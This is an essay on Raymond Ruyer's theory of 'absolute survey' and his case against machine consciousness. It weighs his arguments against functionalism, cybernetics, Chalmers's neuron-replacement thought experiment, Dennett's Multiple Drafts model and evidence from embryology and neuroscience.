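# Raymond Ruyer's theory of "absolute survey" and why he denied that machines can be conscious

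## Ruyer and the claim that a machine could have a mind

Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) was a French philosopher who argued from a theory of consciousness that machines cannot be conscious. When someone looks round a room, the whole visual field is there at once. Ruyer held that the field is present to itself, without a second viewer inside the head watching it, and he called this absolute survey (*survol absolu*). In a machine, he thought, each part acts only on the next, so the whole is never present to anything in it. His opponents claim that whether something has a mind depends on how it is organised. On their view, a state counts as a pain or a belief because of the role it plays among sensations, other states and behaviour, so a machine whose states played the same roles would have pains and beliefs too, whatever it was made of.

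### How Ruyer came to the view

Ruyer came from the Vosges, trained at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and spent most of his career at the University of Nancy, at a distance from the existentialism and phenomenology of his French contemporaries. His doctoral thesis of 1930 defended a form of mechanism, a position close to that of his later opponents. Vaillant, in *Raymond Ruyer, l'impatience métaphysique*, describes him as trying to reduce the mind to mechanical functioning. Conrad notes in *La finalité-harmonie* (2017) that the thesis treated both a chalk circle and someone's idea of a circle as spatial structures. Ruyer took his model from Einstein's theory of relativity rather than from clockwork, because relativity seemed to him to give the physical world a single four-dimensional form, where the older mechanics had only colliding pieces. The thesis treated consciousness as a kind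 of copy. According to Fruteau de Laclos, in *Comment Ruyer est devenu Ruyer* (2017), the mind it describes takes on the structure of real things and does nothing to produce it.

By 1937, in *La Conscience et le corps* (Consciousness and the Body), Ruyer had reversed his earlier view. He now thought that a structure is how a thing appears to someone who observes and measures it from outside. In the one case that people know from the inside, their own brain, the thing in itself is experience. So he took consciousness and the living brain to be the same thing, and then generalised that if every consciousness is a structure, every structure is also a consciousness. This is a version of panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is present throughout nature. But it implies that even a stick or a brick is conscious, and as Vaillant points out, it is hard to say what the subjectivity of a brick would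 be. Ruyer had to admit that some things, among which he came to include machines, are only structures, and much of his later work depends on where he drew the line between these and conscious beings.

Ruyer spent most of the Second World War in Oflag XVII-A, a German camp for captured French officers, and drafted three books there. One of them, a treatise on metaphysics, came out in 1952 as *Néo-finalisme* and has the fullest statement of absolute survey. The camp also held several biologists, including the embryologist Étienne Wolff. Fruteau de Laclos thinks Ruyer's interest in living things should not be credited to Wolff, because Ruyer had already stated his post-war position almost word for word in a 1938 lecture on "the psychological and the vital".

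Ruyer published *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information*, his book on automatic machines, in 1954, two years after *Néo-finalisme*, and revised it for a new edition in 1967. Its central thought, as Gagnon puts it in *Ruyer and His Elements Towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination* (2024), is that there is no information without an informer, so some consciousness has to frame the task before a machine can carry it out. Alyosha Edlebi's English translation of *Neofinalism* appeared in 2016, and four translators brought out *Cybernetics and the Origin of Information* in 2024. Gagnon mentions Alix Veilhan's suggestion that Ruyer was never really in dialogue with the cyberneticians and was mostly developing his own project. Gagnon has doubts about this, but it is still a reason to take the opposing view from its own texts and not from Ruyer's account of it.

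### Step-by-step causation, aggregates and true forms

Ruyer thought all of classical physics described a world of action *de proche en proche*, or step-by-step causation. On a billiard table, for example, the cue ball hits a second ball, which hits a third, which drops into a pocket. The layout of the whole table affects each ball only through whatever touches it. Ruyer eventually decided that relativity also described the world this way, and that the unified form he had admired in 1930 was no real advance on step-by-step causation.

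An aggregate is a collection whose parts have only outside relations of this sort. A crowd in a railway station is an example. It has a density, and one can use statistics to predict where it will jam, but only the individual people in it see, decide and get annoyed.

A true form, by contrast, has a unity of its own. Each person in the station is a true form, and so is the kitten someone is carrying in a basket. The kitten grew its brain and stomach while it was already alive, and nobody finished assembling it and then set it going. Smith's review of the English *Neofinalism*, *Raymond Ruyer and the Metaphysics of Absolute Forms* (2017), explains that for Ruyer even the simplest living thing is never "fully assembled" and keeps forming itself for as long as it exists. A bicycle, however, does nothing until all its parts are in place, and after that it only runs.

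Ruyer therefore groups the bicycle with the crowd, even though it is much better organised, because its organisation came from the person who built it. He had made a similar point about a house in a 1939 article. Somebody's plan, not the stones, explains the shape of the house. Once in position, the stones act on one another step by step, and this can in turn affect the shape. Ruyer called the plan's influence "descending" causality and the stones' influence "ascending". In his view a machine also gets its organisation from somebody's plan, however well its parts work together.

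Ruyer's objection concerns how the parts of a thing are connected, not whether it is made of metal or silicon. His distinction between true forms and aggregates does not match the usual one between living and lifeless things. Smith lists molecules among the true forms, along with cells, embryos and brains, while clouds and gases are aggregates of molecules. Ruyer's opponents also think that the relations between the parts matter and the material does not, but they disagree with him about whether cause and effect between the parts is enough.

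### The case for the machine

Ruyer complained in 1966 that nobody seriously believes a conscious human being is a robot, yet everyone is ready to explain life and human beings by automatism. He found this bizarrely inconsistent. The first argument for explaining them this way grew out of a failed weapons project. During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces Wiener's idea of purpose to this project. On that idea, purposeful behaviour is behaviour that closes the gap between how things are and a goal. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth set this out in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page paper that became one of the founding texts of cybernetics.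 The field got its name from Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), which described it as the study of control and communication in the animal and the machine.

Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignore its internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands do not move towards any final state. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. Signals from the target indicate how far off course the torpedo is, the steering reduces the error, and the cycle repeats until it hits. Engineers call this negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that all purposeful behaviour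 needs it.

They then apply the idea to people. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the purpose and not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, the hand swings from side to side, more widely as the glass gets nearer the mouth, and the water spills. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback misses its target in the same way, overshooting one way and then further the other. Because of this similarity, they propose that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in movement. This is the best part of the paper and, I think, the most impressive evidence on this side before philosophers joined the debate, because it uses an engineering concept to produce a medical hypothesis.

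The paper is less helpful on experience. A torpedo may correct its course without feeling anything, and Ruyer could accept the paper's whole account of the torpedo's movements and still ask who gave it the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues say only that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms has appeared "so far", and they allow that anyone who studied the insides of both would find deep differences.

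Getting from purpose to mind required an account of internal states, which functionalism provides. Sprague, in *Functionalism*, records that the American philosopher Jerry Fodor counted cybernetics among its foundations. The stock example is pain. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and which tends in turn to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the state to end and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Some type of nerve activity may fill this role in humans, but something in silicon could fill it in an android, and the android would then be in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mouse trap, which can be anything that catches mice, whereas a diamond has to be made of a particular material.

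Hilary Putnam gave the view a more exact form. In *The nature of mental states* (1975), he proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, which he describes with a machine table. The table gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory inputs, but it does not specify what the states consist of. On his account, an organism that can feel pain needs, among other things, something like a set of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and damage sensors whose signals rank very low among its preferences.

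Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory must find a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses share when they are in pain, and that no creature without pain could have. The same goes for every other psychological state. If hunger has a different chemistry in an octopus and in a dog, the theory fails, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case would be found. People judge that an animal is hungry or in pain from its behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. This argument does not commit him to materialism, since he remarks that a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could have a machine table.

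Putnam also has a condition meant to exclude Ruyer's crowd, or something very like it. He stipulates that no organism that feels pain may divide into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for pain. This stops a swarm of bees from counting as a single organism in pain. Ruyer also wanted to exclude the swarm, but he had a theory of why it lacks unity, whereas Putnam simply adds a condition.

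Fodor opens *The Mind-Body Problem* (1981), published in *Scientific American*, by asking whether calculating machines could have pains, and answers that functionalism makes this a logical possibility. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky went further, claiming that some machines were already "potentially more conscious than are people" (quoted in Harris, *The History of AI Rights Research*, 2022).

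The logical possibility of a conscious machine is little reason to think that a real one would feel anything, and functionalism's critics have long had vivid counterexamples. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to settle the dispute with a thought experiment about replacing neurons, which Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), calls perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness needs no particular material. Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) begins by assuming the opposite, that a silicon duplicate of someone's brain has exactly the same organisation, down to single neurons, but no experience at all. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) The person's brain is then turned into the duplicate one neuron at a time. Each neuron is replaced by a chip that does the same local job, with tiny transducers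 to convert the electrical and chemical signals at its edges. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, an ordinary digital link can join their chips. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout. At a basketball game, the person exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a headache, both before the first replacement and after the last.

By assumption, experience is present when the replacement of neurons begins and gone when it ends. It might vanish all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then end a rich conscious life, and switching between that neuron and its chip would turn all experience on and off. Chalmers thinks that such a jump would be unlike anything else in the laws of nature, and that any point at which it happened, such as after a quarter or half of the neurons, would be arbitrary. Experience might instead fade gradually. Partway through,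 there would be a person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees a tepid pink but says and believes that it is bright red, and who has a mild twinge but reports a throbbing headache. Joe is neither ill nor irrational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe too, and concludes that experience most likely never fades, so the silicon duplicate has it as well.

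Some real patients are blind and deny it, which looks like a precedent for Joe. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. John Searle, a critic of functionalism, had imagined the middle of the process differently. In his version, the patient realises that everything is going dark and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the system has no room for this new belief, since the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before. That seems right if beliefs must show up in a system's organisation, but someone who doubts that organisation is all there is to a mind may not accept it so readily.

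In a second version of the experiment, the person still has experiences, but their character changes. Suppose that chips gave blue where neurons gave red. A surgeon could then install a silicon copy of part of the brain, no more than a tenth, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, and the person would notice nothing, even while paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even less credible than the case of Joe. He does not claim a proof in either case. Both Joe and the dancing colours are conceivable, and an opponent can accept either without contradiction, but must then also accept a strange picture of how people know their own experience.

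Chalmers also extends the argument beyond silicon. He replaces the chips with tiny people, each doing the job of one neuron, and concludes that a population with the right organisation would be conscious. He says that this may sound absurd, but that it is equally strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce consciousness. Putnam's rule about swarms would exclude this population, so functionalists disagree on this point. Ruyer would consider attributing a mind to a crowd the plainest error of all.

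Ruyer died eight years before Chalmers's paper came out, but to answer it he would have had to contest its starting point, which describes a brain as a set of components whose states depend on one another's earlier states. If that description captures everything that matters, any system with the same organisation should have the same experience, and Ruyer's case against machines fails. But a perfect copy of the organisation might still lack a mind if the description leaves out the unity he called absolute survey. The dispute therefore depends on whether consciousness has this kind of unity, which things in nature have it, and whether a machine assembled from parts could have it.

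## The visual field that needs no viewer

To see the whole top of a table, a person has to stand back from it. In the ninth chapter of *Neofinalism* (2016 in English), Ruyer asked whether the view that the person gets from there also needs someone standing back from it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An eye can take in a tabletop only from a distance. If it rests on the wood, it sees nothing. The tabletop has two dimensions, and the eye needs a third to stand off in.
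2. From a distance, the person gets a visual field in which the tabletop is spread out with all its details.
3. Suppose that this field, like the tabletop, could appear as a whole only to a viewer at a distance from it.
4. There would then have to be a viewer inside the person, looking at the field. That viewer would get a view of the field, a further viewer would have to look at that view, and so on without end.
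5. Nobody would ever finish seeing a table. But people do see tables.
6. So some field is present as a whole without anyone outside it, and the simplest place to stop is the visual field itself.

Ruyer called such a field an absolute surface because it is spread out independently of any outside point of view. *Absolute Domains* (2024), an online commentary on the book, quotes his description of it as a surface "which knows itself without observing itself". He knew this would sound odd to anyone who had learned geometry. According to Conrad, he specified that it was only a quasi-surface and tried several other names for it, including "survey without distance" and the English "self-enjoyment".

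An inner viewer, perhaps a soul, would also stop the regress if it took in the visual field directly and needed no further viewer behind it. But its view of the field would then be a case of absolute survey. Ruyer thought it "puerile" to imagine an extra consciousness on top of the first to do the perceiving and willing.

Ruyer also tested the idea that a sensation is an object in front of an inner eye. Such an object ought to have other sides. A person can walk round a table and see it first from the window and then from the door, but they cannot walk round the sensation they had at the window, because moving replaces it with a new one. This argument works well against the idea of a viewer with a position in space, but less well against philosophers who put the self outside space, since a self like that could not walk round anything. Against them, Ruyer relied on an explanation of how they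 had come to believe in such a self.

### Where the inner viewer comes from

To see an object well, people step back, turn their heads and squint, and they can feel their eyes focusing. The distance between the body and the object is real. According to Conrad, Ruyer thought that people carry this arrangement over to the sensation itself. The head and eyes shrink to a ghostly point called "I", which seems to hover in front of the visual field as the body stood in front of the object. Some philosophers then claimed that this point holds the field together. Ruyer called the habit *mise en scène*, or staging. He had noticed it by his 1930 thesis, and in *La Conscience et le corps* he blamed it for the belief that a field of sensation needs a subject to gather up its points.

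In 1937 Ruyer argued that people can inspect their own visual fields without standing apart from them, answering the objection that all inspection requires such separation. He compared the field with a photograph. Someone who studies a photograph is outside it, whether they want to learn what a man looks like or find out whether the camera was working. People can also use their visual field to learn about the things in front of them, or examine it for signs that their eyesight is going, but they do not step outside the field to check their eyesight. Ruyer thought that only the direction of their thinking changes, and with it the way the sensation is organised.

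Grammar encourages the same mistake. "The seen table" suggests that somebody is seeing it, and so does the hyphenated French *table-vue*. Ruyer therefore wrote *table, vue*. *Vue* can mean "seen" or "a view", and the comma sets it beside the table as a view in its own right, without implying a viewer. In 1966 he explained that people see objects but not their visual fields, which are present without anyone presenting them.

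### A field that puts itself in order

The visual field is unified, but its contents stay distinct. Someone looking at a cup and a saucer on a table sees two things, one to the left of the other. Ruyer said it was hard to decide whether such a field *has* its details or *is* its details, and he concluded that here having and being are the same. Smith stresses that, for Ruyer, causes do not link the details of a perception as they link the parts of a machine. Light from the cup acts on the eye, but the cup in the visual field does not push the saucer into place beside it.

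Ruyer used the contrast between a table and the sight of it against the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Hume considered the argument that the world's order must come from a divine mind, and asked what had put the ideas in that mind in order. If they order themselves, one might as well stop earlier and say that matter orders itself. Ruyer agreed that the explanation has to stop somewhere, but he thought Hume had missed the difference between objects lying on a table and someone's view of them. Books, pens and an ashtray will never tidy themselves, but someone who looks at them already sees a mess to clear up before work or a nice still life to leave alone. Ruyer called the sense that guides an activity its theme.

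A theme is vaguer than a plan. Conrad gives the example of a painter who wants a bright centre against a dark, threatening edge. The painter finds out what this theme requires partly by painting, whereas a blueprint would have settled the whole picture before he began. Conrad also mentions, with approval, an effect in Henri-Georges Clouzot's 1955 film about Picasso, where the pictures seem to paint themselves because the camera hides the painter. Picasso was of course standing in front of the canvas, but there was no second Picasso in front of his brain directing the brushes.

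This reply to Hume is only as strong as the argument about the tabletop. A materialist can agree that people see a cluttered desk in terms of what they want to do, and add that causes in the brain make them see it that way. Since Ruyer identified consciousness with the living brain, he had to deny that step-by-step causation can fully describe a brain, and the desk example does not prove him right. Conrad also worries that the illusion of standing apart from one's perceptions may be useful as well as misleading. A bird of paradise clears a patch of forest floor for its courtship dance, and if children put things there, it will remove them every time, whereas a person can see a mess and leave it alone. Conrad wonders whether the illusion gives people this freedom.

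The Gestalt psychologists, who worked mainly in Germany in the early twentieth century, also held that people perceive organised wholes without an inner organiser. They thought that a perceptual field settles into a form under its own forces. Ruyer objected that this produces only an equilibrium. A heated liquid can form hexagons, but it cannot do so well or badly, because it is not trying to do anything. Gagnon describes a 1958 text in which Ruyer applied the point to choosing a route. All the possible paths are present together in the visual field, and a person can choose a good one without a balance of forces producing the choice. A ball on a hillside rolls to the nearest hollow, but a walker at the top can see three ways down and take the dry one, or misjudge and get wet feet. A Gestalt psychologist could perhaps treat the wish for dry feet as one more force in the field. Ruyer's best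 reply would be that the walker, unlike the ball, can be mistaken.

Ruyer complicated his position by introducing themes. He "vehemently" denied that any geometric dimension outside the field provides a place from which to observe it. But he affirmed just as strongly that a "metaphysical" line runs across the field, with the "I" at one end and the guiding idea at the other. One could fairly ask whether this reintroduces a viewer. Ruyer said it did not, that all talk of a unity surveying its details was metaphor, and that the brain's supposed user disappears with the brain. This is consistent, but it leaves him with guiding ideas that are nowhere in space, and the argument about the table gives no reason to believe in them.

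Absolute survey also extends to time. Someone who hears a tune hears its fourth note as the end of a phrase, although the first note has stopped sounding. If each moment of hearing only caused the next, the listener would hear four notes but no phrase. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had a similar thought in his lectures on nature. Reynolds and Roffe, in *Captivated by life*, quote his remark that when a melody begins, "the last note is there, in its own manner". The claim about time is harder to accept than the one about space, because the first note may simply leave a trace in the brain, so that the listener has the trace and the fourth note together in the present. Absolute survey would then cover the whole visual field but only the present instant. Ruyer's idea can also be compared with "duration", Henri Bergson's name for time as people live through it, and *Survoler le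 temps*, a study of space-time in Ruyer's work, treats the relation between the two as complex.

### Dennett's rival conclusion

Like Ruyer, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the idea of an inner viewer. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he called the place where this viewer would sit the "Cartesian Theater", after Descartes, and argued that the brain contains no such place. Ruyer could have agreed, since he had denied in 1937 that the points of the visual field have to converge on a centre. But Dennett also concluded that there is no single place or moment at which experience comes together. On his "Multiple Drafts" model, different parts of the brain pick out colours, edges and movements at different times and revise one another's results. What a person reports depends partly on when a question or other prompt draws on these results.

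One of Dennett's main examples is an experiment with two coloured spots. A red spot flashes on a screen, and a moment later a green one flashes a little to the side. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. No spot appeared at the halfway point, and the brain had no information about the green spot until it flashed. Perhaps the brain delayed the experience until it could add the movement, or perhaps people saw two still spots and immediately misremembered them. Dennett held that there is no fact about which of these happened. Ruyer's survey of time does not need an exact instant at which the green arrives, because the field takes in a stretch of time. But on his view the moving spot must still either have been in the field or not, and Dennett thought that even this question may have no answer.

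Dennett also suggested a test in which a person draws a playing card without looking at it, stares straight ahead, and moves the card slowly from the edge of vision towards the middle. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before the person can tell whether it is red or black. Dennett argued that people think their whole visual field is full of detail because they find detail wherever they look. This counts against Ruyer, who described the view of the table as grasped in every detail. He could concede this and say that the sharp middle and the vague edge are still present together in one field. He would lose nothing important, since his argument requires the field to be whole but not detailed throughout.

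The more serious problem is that the regress argument assumes a whole visual field is present. It shows only that if such a field is present, no further viewer makes it so. Ruyer made this assumption as soon as he described the person looking at the table, and Dennett rejects it. People who see a table can describe it, put a cup on it and avoid walking into it. Perhaps many processes in the brain do this together, without any one of them ever representing the whole table.

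Ruyer's best answer is in his next chapter, where, as *Absolute Domains* reconstructs it, he applies a similar regress to how things hold together. If A and B hold together only because C joins them, then something must join A to C and something else must join C to B. Each added link creates more joins to explain, so some things must hold together without a link. Suppose one process in the brain registers the cup, another registers the saucer, and a third gets signals from both and registers that the cup is on the left. Either the third process has the cup and the saucer together, or it too consists of parts and the same question arises about them. If nothing has both, it is hard to see how anyone could be looking at a cup beside a saucer.

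A follower of Dennett would answer that the third process only has to produce the right judgement, "the cup is on the left", and can do so without containing a little scene. That is a good account of judging. But the person at the table also seems to see the cup and the saucer together, and Ruyer would say that this seeming is itself the whole he was talking about. For Dennett, it is a belief about one's own experience, which could be false. The regress argument therefore rules out an inner viewer but does not prove that the whole exists. For that, Ruyer has to rely on what seeing is like for the person doing it. This is a strong reason to believe in the whole, but Dennett had already decided not to take such experience at face value.

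### Seeing something

Phenomenologists, who study experience as people live it, have raised a different objection. When someone looks at a table, they argue, the experience is *of* the table. Edmund Husserl's followers said that all consciousness is consciousness of something. Ruyer distrusted this formula because he thought it still put a subject in front of the visual field.

Ruyer made a related charge against Merleau-Ponty. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had written that every organism is a melody that sings itself. Merleau-Ponty explained that the organism does not know the melody, and is only a whole that has meaning for a consciousness that knows it. Ruyer said that this "distorts the truth completely", because the singer comes before the listener. He was again objecting to the use of an onlooker, this time to give a living thing its unity. Reynolds and Roffe note that he was attacking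 Merleau-Ponty's early work, and that the later lectures treated animals and their surroundings as intertwined, with neither coming first. They also think Ruyer's own account puts so much weight on how a living thing forms itself that it risks leaving out the world it perceives.

Ruyer distinguished primary consciousness, the self-presence of any living form, from secondary consciousness, which perceives and thinks by means of a brain. He also held that secondary consciousness is just the primary consciousness of certain areas of the brain. The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras puts the difficulty more exactly by asking whether consciousness *of* something could arise from this. In an interview about his own work, *La phénoménologie et le concept de vie* (Barbaras, Dika and Hackett, 2011), he says that appearing always means appearing *to* someone, who must be distinct from what appears.

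Ruyer could accept this for tables. The person and the table are two things, and he denied only that the person is a further thing looking at the visual field. But he still has to explain why a field that is present to itself should also be a view of the table. In *Neofinalism*, he explains that outside stimuli modulate the cortex, so that the field takes on the form of outside objects. Light also leaves the form of a table on a photographic plate, though, and Ruyer did not think the plate saw anything. He would say that the brain, unlike the plate, is present to itself. That may explain why the brain's field is conscious at all, but not why the person is conscious of the table.

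## Which things in nature have absolute survey

As Vaillant recounts, Ruyer refused to treat the human "I" as unrelated to the rest of nature. He held that the visual field is the living cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The cortex grows from a fertilised egg, which consists of molecules, and Ruyer looked for the same self-presence at every stage. He therefore could not rule out machine consciousness just because machines are not human or even alive.

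Ruyer denied that aggregates have absolute survey. Smith mentions his claim that an elephant is a more microscopic being than a soap bubble. The bubble is a collection of molecules that happen to form a round film, whereas the elephant, despite its size, has a unity of its own, as a molecule does. To defend this distinction, Ruyer had to explain what kind of bond makes many things into one.

### What holds a molecule together

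Glue holds two boards together, but it does not get its stickiness from smaller dabs of glue between its own particles. Gagnon (2016), in *La métaphysique de Raymond Ruyer dans son rapport à la théologie naturelle*, uses this example to introduce Ruyer's thinking about bonds. This is the regress of joins again. If every bond needed a go-between, one join would become two, then four, and 1,024 after ten rounds. Ruyer concluded that some things must hold together without a go-between.

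Ruyer thought that quantum physics had found such things, and gave the water molecule as an example. Physicists describe an electron by a wave function, which they use to calculate the chance of finding it in any given place. When two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom come close, their wave functions partly overlap, and an energy of interaction appears that holds the molecule together. Without the overlap, Ruyer wrote, "there would be no molecule at all". Nobody can say which of the shared electrons belongs to which atom, so he concluded that the electrons lose some of their individuality and the molecule gains it.

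Grosz (2012), in *Deleuze, Ruyer and Becoming-Brain*, reads Ruyer as counting atoms as true forms but molecules as secondary beings, made of externally connected atoms. This is hard to reconcile with the passage on water, where Ruyer calls the molecule a genuine unity. Sauvagnargues (2025), in *The Organizing Dynamism and Its Egg*, follows that passage and treats water as a new "domain", in which the hydrogen atoms do not simply sit beside the oxygen.

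Ruyer was right that billiard balls are a bad model for a chemical bond. Chemists calculate the bond from a single wave function that covers all the electrons, and in general they cannot build that function by describing each electron separately. But the regress shows only that some bonds are basic. A physicist can accept this and stop at the laws of quantum mechanics, without supposing that the molecule is present to itself. Ruyer supposed it because he thought holding together and knowing oneself as a whole were a single activity, as *Absolute Domains* explains. People know one such unity from the inside, their own field of consciousness, and he generalised from it to the others. I think this is the weakest step in the extension, because it rests on a single case.

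Ruyer called it obviously absurd to think that a water molecule has an organism's kind of unity. He wanted to find what a molecule, an organism and a consciousness have in common. One difference between them is memory. A species has a memory that countless individuals can take up again, but an atom never interrupts its activity and so has nothing to resume. Smith concludes from such passages that "panpsychist" is the wrong word for Ruyer. But in *There Is No Subconscious*, an essay from an unpublished late work, Ruyer says that "panpsychism is true". The word seems fair as long as it covers very modest kinds of mind.

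### The amoeba and the embryo

Ruyer found more evidence in living things, because they appear to pursue ends. An amoeba is a single cell with no stomach, eyes or nerves, yet it hunts, surrounds its prey with a temporary limb and digests it. Ruyer drew on the American biologist Herbert Jennings, who had watched single-celled animals respond to irritation in several ways. Vaillant notes that researchers at Harvard Medical School repeated some of these observations in 2019 with *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to surfaces. When something irritates it, it may bend away, reverse the beat of its tiny hairs, contract, or let go and swim off. Ruyer liked the English writer Samuel Butler's remark that, from humans down to the amoeba, organisation diminishes faster than mind does.

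These observations show that a cell can act as a unit without a nervous system, but not that it is present to itself. Biologists can explain some of this unity physically. In certain crawling cells, for instance, the advancing edge stretches the membrane, and the tension makes a second edge less likely to form elsewhere. Ruyer would call this explanation a description from outside.

Ruyer's argument from the embryo begins with the undisputed fact that "the organism forges its nervous systems before using it", a passage quoted in *A Gaseous Vertebrate* (2024), another commentary on *Neofinalism*. A cook needs a brain to make a stew, but the cook's stomach, which mixes and heats food much as a kitchen does, formed without any brain to design it. Ruyer thought it arbitrary to see a purpose in the saucepan and none in the stomach. He also did not want to invoke a divine cook with a supernatural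 brain, so he attributed the purpose to the growing organism.

Since the early embryo has no brain, its consciousness can only be of the primary kind, a presence to itself without any perception of outside things. Ruyer compared this to having one's eyes closed. Someone who shuts their eyes still has a dark visual field, whereas they have no visual field at all for the space behind their head. He described the early embryo as a completely dark vision, conscious of what it is forming and of nothing else. In this it is like the French scientist François Arago, who, according to an anecdote, was so absorbed that he went on writing equations on the black side of a carriage as if it were a blackboard.

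Comparing the embryo to a person with closed eyes is less helpful than it looks, because the person still has a retina and a cortex and the embryo has neither. Something can also produce a property that it lacks. A kiln makes watertight pots without being watertight, and embryos might likewise make conscious brains without being conscious. To rule this out, Ruyer needed evidence that embryos and brains work in the same way, as wholes.

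### Rats, sea urchins and newts

Ruyer found evidence of absolute survey in the brain's equipotentiality, the capacity of one region to do another's work. The term comes from the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who trained rats to run mazes and removed between a few per cent and well over half of the cortex, either before or after the training. The rats' performance depended mainly on how much he removed and very little on where. In a 1943 paper that Gagnon cites, rats that were already blind lost the maze habit when Lashley damaged the visual part of the cortex, so that region must have been doing something besides seeing.

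Ruyer was struck that a rat with brain damage did not forget just the third turn and remember the rest, and that a rat whose usual route was blocked could find another. He inferred that the goal of reaching the food has no location in the brain or anywhere else in space. Lashley did not go so far. He opened *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930) by observing that psychologists came closest to general agreement in looking to physiology for the final explanation of behaviour.

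Later work supports part of this. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille, and disrupting it causes mistakes. But mazes were poorly suited to locating memories, because a rat can find its way by sight, touch and smell, and a large cut is likely to damage more of these senses than a small one. Lashley had also concentrated on the cortex. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues found that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, could not learn where a platform was hidden in cloudy water, while rats that had lost only some cortex could. In 2012 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tagged the hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box. When they later activated those cells with light, the mice froze in a different box where nothing bad had happened.

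A memory can still involve cells in many regions, but that does not place it outside space. Artificial neural networks also keep much of what they have learned when engineers delete some of their connections, and this can be explained without a goal outside space. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga argues that the felt unity of the mind is a by-product of many independent modules. Gagnon presents this view as the exact opposite of Ruyer's programme and objects to passing it off as a finding of hard science.

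In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch shook sea urchin embryos apart when they had only two cells. Each cell could grow into a complete, though small, larva, whereas cutting a machine in two would have left him with two broken halves. Hans Spemann tied a loop round newt eggs through the middle of the grey crescent, a pale band that marks the future back. A tight loop produced two embryos, and a loose one produced a single animal with two heads. Ruyer compared this to tying a string round a painter's canvas and getting two canvases and two painters. On his view, the embryo has no artist separate from it, so dividing the embryo also divides the artist.

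In later experiments, tissue from the future back of one newt embryo, grafted onto the belly of another, caused a second nervous system to form there. When biologists exchanged tissue between frogs and newts, frog tissue on a newt's head grew the suckers of a tadpole, although newt larvae have a different organ there, the balancer. Ruyer compared the surrounding tissue to a teacher who tells a child to recite a poem that the child must already know. He thought the grafted tissue's response came from a memory of the species that lies outside space, and that the genes were at most instruments of this memory.

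Biology has since moved a long way past Ruyer on these points. The frog tissue grows suckers because it has frog genes. Signals from neighbouring cells switch different genes on and off, so the same graft, with the same chromosomes, can develop differently in different places. Ruyer had taken this difference as evidence that genes could not decide what a graft becomes. The two halves of a newt egg are also not always equal. If the loop leaves the whole grey crescent on one side, the other half forms only a lump of belly tissue. Reynolds and Roffe point out that research on DNA did not fully enter French university teaching until the 1970s, which excuses some of these mistakes in *Néo-finalisme* but is less of an excuse for Ruyer's last writings. Vaillant concludes that Ruyer wrongly took unexplained phenomena to be inexplicable.

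Ruyer replied that a signalling system works only within an overall scheme, as railway signals do, so the cells' signals presuppose a whole that coordinates them. But embryos seem to manage without such a scheme. In 2005 Bruno Reversade and Edward De Robertis showed that frog embryos have sources of signals at both the back and the belly, and that these sources adjust to each other when the embryo loses one side. When the researchers blocked four of the signals, nervous tissue spread over the whole outer layer. The embryo's ability to restore the whole thus depends on chemicals acting on cells, one after another, so it is no longer good evidence against step-by-step causation.

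### Why a brain is not a crowd of neurons

A more basic objection is that the brain seems to be an aggregate by Ruyer's own definition. A neuron fires, releases chemicals at its far end, and makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire, which looks like step-by-step causation.

Ruyer replied that observed nerve activity and consciousness complement each other, as Gagnon puts it, rather than running in parallel with each event in one matched to an event in the other. The idea recalls quantum physics, where an experiment that shows an electron as a particle cannot at the same time show it as a wave. An observer recording from neurons has to pick them out and follow the signal from one to another, and so finds a chain, while the person whose brain it is has the whole field. Ruyer therefore never expected an observer to find absolute survey among the neurons.

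If the inside of a mind never shows from outside, a microscope cannot refute Ruyer's theory, but step-by-step activity in some other object also cannot prove that the object has no inside. Ruyer also granted that if everything in the nerves obeyed classical physics, the field of consciousness would have only a "false existence". His view therefore depends partly on facts about nerves, and those facts have not supported it. In 1952, the year *Néo-finalisme* appeared, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that treat the nerve impulse as an ordinary electrical process, and neuroscientists still use them.

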